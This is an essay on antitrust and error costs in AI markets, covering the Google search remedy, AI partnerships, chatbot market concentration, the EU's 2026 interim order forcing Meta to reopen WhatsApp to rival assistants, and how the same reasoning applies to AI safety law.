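In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including two of its three founders, and paid about $620 million to license its technology. In the United States, the FTC demanded documents about the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships in January 2024. A year later its staff published a report raising concerns, but the agency did not challenge the partnerships. The Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the idea in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice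 of new AI investments.

Most of the European cases ended because the deal did not legally count as a merger or the target was too small, so the decisions don't show whether the partnerships harmed competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown, found other suppliers and begun to compete with their own investors, so banning the partnerships at the start would probably have been a false positive. No clear false negative has appeared so far.

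The investigations may still have had an effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were examining the relationship. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to want more computing power than Microsoft could supply. As with the cartels that ended in a confession, it is hard to separate the effects of market pressure from those of the threat of enforcement. Inflection is the closest parallel to Instagram because it was an independent rival that largely left the consumer market, but Inflection was a much weaker competitor than Instagram became.

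### Google search as a test of market correction

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the exclusive default. Google had handled about 80% of US searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. Its dominance had therefore lasted at least 13 years when ChatGPT appeared, longer than the eight-year average for the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied.

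The government then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He let Google keep paying for default placement. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). No witness at the original trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedy hearing treated it as a central issue.

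Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* takes this as a sign that technology was already restoring competition, as the court was meant to do. Singh sees the same ruling as showing the harm of delay, because by the time the government had proved its case, the prospect of AI competition had weakened the remedy. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, makes a similar complaint about a second case, in which Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google's advertising technology business to be an illegal monopoly but declined in September 2026 to break it up.

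Both sides can cite the search case because a serious new rival has arrived but Google's monopoly has not clearly ended. Mehta found that tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to search for, but that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines and no rival had taken market share from Google. In May 2025 Apple executives blamed AI for a drop in searches on Safari. More than a billion people now use AI, but chatbot usage alone doesn't measure how much of its power Google has lost. Many of those people still use Google too, and Google puts its own AI answers at the top of its results.

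Two technology policy specialists, Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, told the appeals court in August 2026 that AI cannot keep Google's monopoly in check because money from the monopoly paid for the AI. PPC Land's *google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 ai model share* describes their brief. The objection is a good one for Gemini, but it doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI built without Google's money.

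Google is appealing the whole judgment. The states want the court to end the default payments, according to a filing summarized in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, listed oral argument as not yet scheduled. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, Law360 reported in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

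Mehta's restraint will look wise if chatbots eventually take over much of search, although the market will have taken more than 15 years to correct Google's dominance. If Google instead extends that dominance to AI answers, the mild remedy will look like a false negative.

### Competition at each layer

Barnett divides the industry into layers and finds that the number of competitors generally rises from chips towards the products that people use. The picture is broadly the same in late 2026:

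| Layer | Leading companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD; Google and Amazon design their own | High, with Nvidia well ahead |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | High, with about 60% of spending going to the top three in 2025 |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; open-weight models, the best of them Chinese | Many developers, few at the front |
| Applications | Dozens of companies in coding, images, video and music | Low, except for general chatbots |

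General chatbots are a large exception. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the US market, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4%, Perplexity 7.4% and Gemini almost 6%. The usual measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, is about 5,800. Under US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The shares come from StatCounter, which counts visits that chatbots send to other websites, so they measure use only roughly and miss, for example, Google's AI answers within search. Businesses choose differently from consumers. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a 2026 post opposing early intervention, says Anthropic is ahead among business customers and argues that the market has not tipped towards any large technology company.

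Entry has been vigorous. By August 2025 investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent developers of general models. Barnett takes such sums as a sign that capital is not a barrier to entry, but this is hard to reconcile with his argument that ordinary venture investors might not have financed OpenAI. He also reports that large technology firms invested in 648 AI companies between mid-2019 and 2025. That total combines the firms' separate lists of investments, so it counts a company such as Anthropic once for each of them that invested in it.

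A market with many rivals can still tip, meaning that one company gets so far ahead that the others can no longer catch up. Vaheesan recalls that AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos were all competing in search when Google arrived in the late 1990s. Tipping depends on whether being ahead helps a company get further ahead. If a company with 60% of users attracts 75% of new users because its size makes its product better, its share will rise, however many rivals remain. Its share will fall if it attracts only 50% of new users.

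A lead in AI could grow through data from users, a chatbot's memory of past conversations, default placement on phones, or a model good enough to speed up work on its successor. But customers can use several models at once, and software can send each request to whichever is cheapest or best, which makes tipping less likely. Barnett adds that open models can overturn a leader quickly, as Google's free Android system did to Nokia, whose Symbian software fell from 37% of the mobile market in early 2009 to 4% five years later. However, Android and Apple's iPhone then divided the market between them, so Nokia's fall did not keep the market open to others. Even lively competition in models would not prevent tipping in chips or cloud computing, which nearly all model developers have to buy.

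### Agreements among AI companies

Easterbrook's argument gives clearer guidance on agreements between rivals, because he did not extend his leniency to naked restraints, which are agreements that serve only to limit competition. US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In a 2026 comment, the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University that generally favors light regulation, asked for new guidance that weighs the harm of wrongly blocking collaboration against the harm of wrongly allowing it. Abbott argues that smaller AI companies often need partners for computing power, data or distribution, so official suspicion of collaboration could reduce competition.

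Project Glasswing shows where cooperation might become hard to distinguish from a cartel. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. In a ProMarket article, Singh warns that the group could break antitrust law and needs oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. Fixing software is a joint productive activity, so Easterbrook's exception for naked restraints would cover a side agreement on prices but not the project itself.

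Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, the Associated Press reported. They based the claim on public statements by the companies' leaders favoring a slowdown. Each leader could hold that view independently, or could want rivals to slow down while their own company pressed ahead, so the statements are not in themselves an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Amodei's request suggests that he was worried about the legal risk of an agreement, but it does not show that the companies had made one.

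If AI companies did agree to slow down, the legality of the agreement would depend on its terms. A bare promise to delay new models would restrict output and produce nothing, so it would be illegal under Easterbrook's own scheme. Shared safety tests could be part of a joint effort to make better products, and a court would then apply the rule of reason. Good intentions would probably not make a bare promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that wanted to agree on a slowdown would therefore need an exemption authorized by Congress.

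## Orders and rules imposed before harm is proved

Competition authorities blocked none of the AI partnerships they investigated, but several acted within months when Meta shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. They used interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority imposes before deciding whether a company broke the law. Easterbrook warned against acting on conduct that nobody yet understands, but he was worried about precedents that last for decades, and interim measures expire.

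### Meta closes WhatsApp to rival assistants

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through an interface that Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI developers used it to offer their assistants inside the app. Luzia, one of the smaller ones, arrived in April 2023, and Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity followed over the next two years. From November 2024 Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies, according to Schrepel's (2026) *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, a close reading of the European Commission's decision.

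On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude every general-purpose assistant except its own, Meta AI. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It added Meta's new terms to that case and issued an interim order on December 24, ten weeks after Meta announced the terms. Meta responded by readmitting rivals in Italy for a fee. Brazil's authority issued its own order on January 12, but a federal court soon suspended it at Meta's request, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*.

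In March 2026 Meta replaced the Europe-wide ban with a fee of about 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the user's country. At those rates, a company whose assistant sent a user ten replies a day would owe Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month for that user. The Commission concluded that the fee kept rivals out as effectively as the ban had. In May, while the two sides discussed a settlement, Meta offered a month of free access.

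On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

Truth on the Market's *Act First, Learn Later*, a critical article from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists what other authorities did at about the same time. Turkey gave Meta a month to admit rival assistants. Italy closed its case once the Commission extended its investigation to Italy. Brazil's authority imposed a daily fine on Meta for refusing access, but a federal court in São Paulo suspended it in June.

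### The Commission's case for acting early

The Commission can impose interim measures only if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had done so only once before under the current law, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

The European Commission found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company may usually keep rivals off its own infrastructure unless they can't do without it. In February 2025, however, the court dropped that condition for infrastructure that a company had developed for others to use. The Commission put WhatsApp's business interface in this category, so it did not have to show that rivals needed WhatsApp to survive. Schrepel examined 676 Commission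 decisions and found no other that cited the 2025 ruling. He also found no earlier order against a dominant company in which the Commission had set the price of access at zero.

Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that without the order, the market could have tipped before the investigation ended, "as we saw in digital markets in the past". Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* describes how that might happen. Assistants that reach people early gain users and data, and a later ruling might not be able to undo that advantage.

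The Commission published its full decision on October 20, 2026. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta's first argument may matter more to irreparable harm than to access. ChatGPT already led the chatbot market when it joined WhatsApp in December 2024, so it evidently did not need the app. A small company such as Luzia might depend on it, and a few months without access could put that company out of business for good. But losing Luzia would not tip the market while Meta AI still had to compete with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The market would tip only if WhatsApp brought Meta AI so many users that even these rivals fell permanently behind, or if exclusion removed the newcomers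 most likely to challenge them. Both are possible, but neither had happened by June 2026.

ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported Meta's complaint that the order lets "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The Commission also imposed interim measures in 2001, on the health-data company IMS Health. The court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew the order.

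The International Center for Law & Economics argues that orders of this kind "front-load the costs of being wrong". If Meta's conduct is harmless, Meta loses money and control of its product immediately, years before anyone establishes that the order was a mistake. This is true, but if the conduct is harmful, waiting also harms users and excluded rivals immediately. The center also objects, in Truth on the Market's *Brussels’ AI Squeeze*, that the market is "intensely competitive" and that the Commission is protecting competitors. ChatGPT accounts for about 75% of US chatbot use, so "intensely competitive" is an overstatement. But Meta was not the leader, which makes it harder to believe that the market was about to tip towards Meta.

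### Easterbrook's filters in a new market

Under Easterbrook's scheme, a case must pass all five filters before a court looks at it closely. The WhatsApp case would pass the first, because Meta appears to have market power in messaging. It might also pass the second, because Meta could profit by steering WhatsApp's users to its own assistant even if they would have preferred another. But Meta could also have had an innocent reason to charge other assistants, which were sending large numbers of messages over its network for free.

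The case would have trouble passing the third filter because it concerned one company's terms, not a practice common to the whole industry. People could still use ChatGPT in its own app or on the web, and Easterbrook would have considered that choice enough protection.

The fourth filter, which checks whether output fell and whether the practice survived for about five years, could not work here. Meta's policy was less than eight months old when the Commission acted. Use of AI assistants was rising quickly for reasons unrelated to WhatsApp, so any harm would have appeared as slower growth, which is much harder to detect than a fall. Measuring the whole industry's output, as Baker proposes, would not have helped.

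The last filter also counts against the case, because Easterbrook distrusted lawsuits by rivals and competing AI companies had complained to the Commission. Half of the complainants were American, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the Commission was favoring European companies.

Easterbrook's scheme would have ended this case early, but that is little evidence of whether Meta's conduct was harmful, because the fourth filter would end any case about a new practice. Easterbrook could accept this because he expected the market to repair most of the damage in the meantime. If a market can tip within five years, the filter would allow a case to proceed only after the damage had become permanent.

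### How likely the harm must be

The earlier duration model shows how much depends on whether the harm is permanent. It is only an illustration, again with a yearly cost of $1 for either mistake and a 5% discount for later costs.

A mistaken order that lasts the full three years costs about $2.79. If the authority does nothing and the conduct turns out to cause reversible harm, the harm lasts until the final decision after three years, unless it fades sooner. If it fades at the rate at which the prosecuted cartels ended, one in eight per year, doing nothing costs about $2.33. The order is then worth imposing if the probability of harm exceeds 2.79/(2.79 + 2.33), or about 54%. If the rate counts only the cartels that ended without any help from the authorities, the threshold is 51%.

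If the market tips for good, the harm never ends and costs $20. The threshold then falls to 2.79/(2.79 + 20), or about 12%. An authority that is unsure whether harmful conduct would tip the market should use a figure in between:

| Chance that the harm, if it occurs, is permanent | Threshold if the mistake lasts three years | Threshold if the mistake lasts 29 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 84% |
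| 10% | 40% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 51% |
| Certain | 12% | 37% |

Both sides could accept the arithmetic and still disagree about WhatsApp. Ribera's remarks about markets no longer open to challenge belong near the bottom of the table, and the center's description of an intensely competitive market belongs near the top. They therefore disagree mostly about irreversibility. There is little evidence on that, but the competition among chatbots since 2022 suggests a fairly low chance of permanent harm from this policy. The thresholds also apply only if the order would prevent the harm. If a market would have tipped even with WhatsApp open, the order has no benefit to offset its cost.

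The right-hand column is included because the reasoning behind an order can still affect companies after the order expires. The Commission held that a dominant company that has voluntarily opened such a platform cannot later argue that giving access would weaken its incentive to invest. A company designing its next platform may decide it is safer never to let others in, since the stricter *Bronner* test protects infrastructure that a company builds for its own use. Nobody would complain about a platform that never opened, so authorities would have trouble noticing the mistake. Easterbrook and Manne described the same process for abandoned business practices, and it is the best argument against the WhatsApp order. The column uses 29 years because *Albrecht*, the mistaken ban on maximum resale prices, lasted that long.

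The General Court could remove this problem much sooner by rejecting the Commission's reasoning. The courts in the *IMS Health* and Brazilian cases intervened within months, far faster than the US Supreme Court did in correcting *Dr. Miles*. An interim order gives its target a reason to appeal immediately, whereas a long-standing ban mostly affects companies that have already adapted to it.

The Commission could also have chosen a milder order, such as capping the fee at a level that covered Meta's costs but let small assistants afford to stay. This would have reduced the harm from a mistake, but working out the right price might have taken much of the time the Commission was trying to save. Schrepel notes that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful.

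### Rules that apply in advance

An ex ante rule binds certain companies in advance, without proof of harm in the particular case. The main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which gives the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, a fixed list of duties. WhatsApp is a gatekeeper service, but the Commission relied on ordinary competition law against Meta because none of the duties fitted the case. Steptoe points out that the closest duty requires messaging services to connect with rival messaging services and does not mention AI assistants. The EU adopted the law two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

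The act did let the Commission intervene against Google. On July 16, 2026, the Commission told Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android features that Google's own AI services have. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The Commission reasoned that Gemini was "uniquely placed" to become the leading assistant on mobile devices. That is a prediction, and the act did not require the Commission to prove first that Google had harmed anyone.

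Apple's response to the same law shows what a false positive might look like. On June 8 Apple announced that its new Siri AI features would not launch in the EU with iOS 27. It blamed the act's interoperability duties, which require it to make its devices work with rival products. The Commission reportedly refused Apple's request for an 18-month exemption and called the delay a business choice. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reported that the Commission also publicly rejected Apple's accusations.

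Both accounts could be right. Apple chose to withhold the features, but it might not have done so without the law. It also had a motive to make the law look harmful, because it would benefit from weaker duties. The loss to Europeans is visible, which is unusual for a false positive, and Apple can reverse it by launching the features later. Counting the duty as a mistake would also require knowing how much European users gain if rival assistants work properly on their iPhones, which nobody can measure yet.

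The UK chose a narrower rule in June 2026, when the Competition and Markets Authority imposed its first AI-related requirement on Google under the country's new digital-markets regime. The rule governs how Google may use publishers' content in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Publishers rely on Google for readers, so few could protest by withdrawing from search altogether. The rule may help them bargain, but it could make the answers worse if many publishers withhold their work.

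### Whether these mistakes would last

Easterbrook observed that rulemaking can undo regulations but not antitrust rulings. His argument about lasting mistakes is therefore weaker against rules that an authority can amend. The Digital Markets Act requires the Commission to review it every three years, and the Commission published the first review in the first half of 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). In the UK, a company's designation under the new regime lapses after five years unless the authority renews it.

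The power to amend a rule may go unused. The US government controlled airline fares and routes from 1938 until Congress voted to deregulate in 1978, although many economists had concluded long before that the controls kept fares too high. The established airlines liked the protection, which fits Easterbrook's expectation that firms sheltered by a mistaken ban would defend it. If each review of the Digital Markets Act, held every three years, had a one-in-three chance of removing a mistaken duty, the duty would last nine years on average, about as long as the ban on dealer territories under *Schwinn*.

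An expiry date is a better safeguard than a review, because someone has to act to keep the rule in force. The WhatsApp order ends in June 2029 even if the Commission does nothing, while a duty under the Digital Markets Act continues until the EU changes it. With an expiry date, however, a company may wait for a useful rule to run out, and smaller rivals may hesitate to invest in a product that depends on it.

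### The case for precaution and the case against early laws

EU environmental policy follows a precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have confirmed it. A similar principle in competition policy would let them act against a serious risk of tipping before they could prove harm. The argument is strongest when waiting brings useful information but the harm would be permanent. A temporary order then keeps the market open while the authority learns more and can still reverse its decision. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, praised the WhatsApp proceedings on these grounds and called interim measures "a powerful tool to intervene early to prevent harm".

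Precaution needs a limit, because almost any conduct by a large company could conceivably tip a market. Early intervention can also cause permanent losses, for instance if a developer abandons a product it would otherwise have released. Requiring specific evidence that harm would be irreversible would keep precaution from becoming a presumption against large companies. Evidence that users rarely switch assistants, or that extra users measurably improve a model, would count. General comparisons with search or social media should count for much less.

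Abbott opposes early legislation, arguing that complex rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Audits, reports and legal advice cost a startup nearly as much as they cost Google, which can spread the expense over far more sales. He adds that a company forced to share its data has less reason to collect and clean it. The argument about compliance costs is strong against rules that cover every AI developer, but much weaker against the Digital Markets Act and the UK regime, which bind only a few very large companies. The argument about data also applies to those regimes wherever they require data sharing.

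The WhatsApp episode is another argument against early legislation. EU lawmakers wrote a detailed list of duties for digital platforms in 2022, and three years later the list did not cover one of the first serious disputes over access for AI assistants. A law drafted now for AI markets could also miss the next dispute while still restricting conduct that no longer matters. Interim measures avoid this problem because they respond to something a company has done, but they can also be slow. The Commission took nearly eight months, partly because it must follow most of the steps of a full investigation, including written replies and an oral hearing. Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that the EU could shorten the procedure without lowering the standard of proof, which seems more promising than a longer list of duties.

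### Error costs in AI safety law

Legislators can apply the same error-cost comparison to AI safety laws. Here a false positive is a rule that blocks a safe and useful system, and a false negative is a failure to stop a dangerous one. Easterbrook's reasons for preferring false negatives do not apply to these laws, because new sellers can bring down a monopoly price but cannot undo an accident. If an AI system helps someone release a dangerous virus, a competitor's safer model does not help the people already infected.

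More competition could even increase the danger. If each of five developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be almost 5%. Competition does reward safety when customers can judge it and would be harmed without it, as with a coding assistant that might delete their files. It protects people who never bought the product much less.

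A case for leniency in safety law therefore needs other premises. One could argue that serious accidents are very unlikely, that the proposed rules would not prevent them, that the threat of lawsuits already makes developers careful enough, or that delay would cause deaths, for example by holding back a model that speeds up medical research. Any of these might be true of a particular law, but evidence about cartels and precedents cannot establish that. Easterbrook's assumption that most conduct is beneficial is not enough either, because one sufficiently bad accident could outweigh the benefits of many harmless systems.
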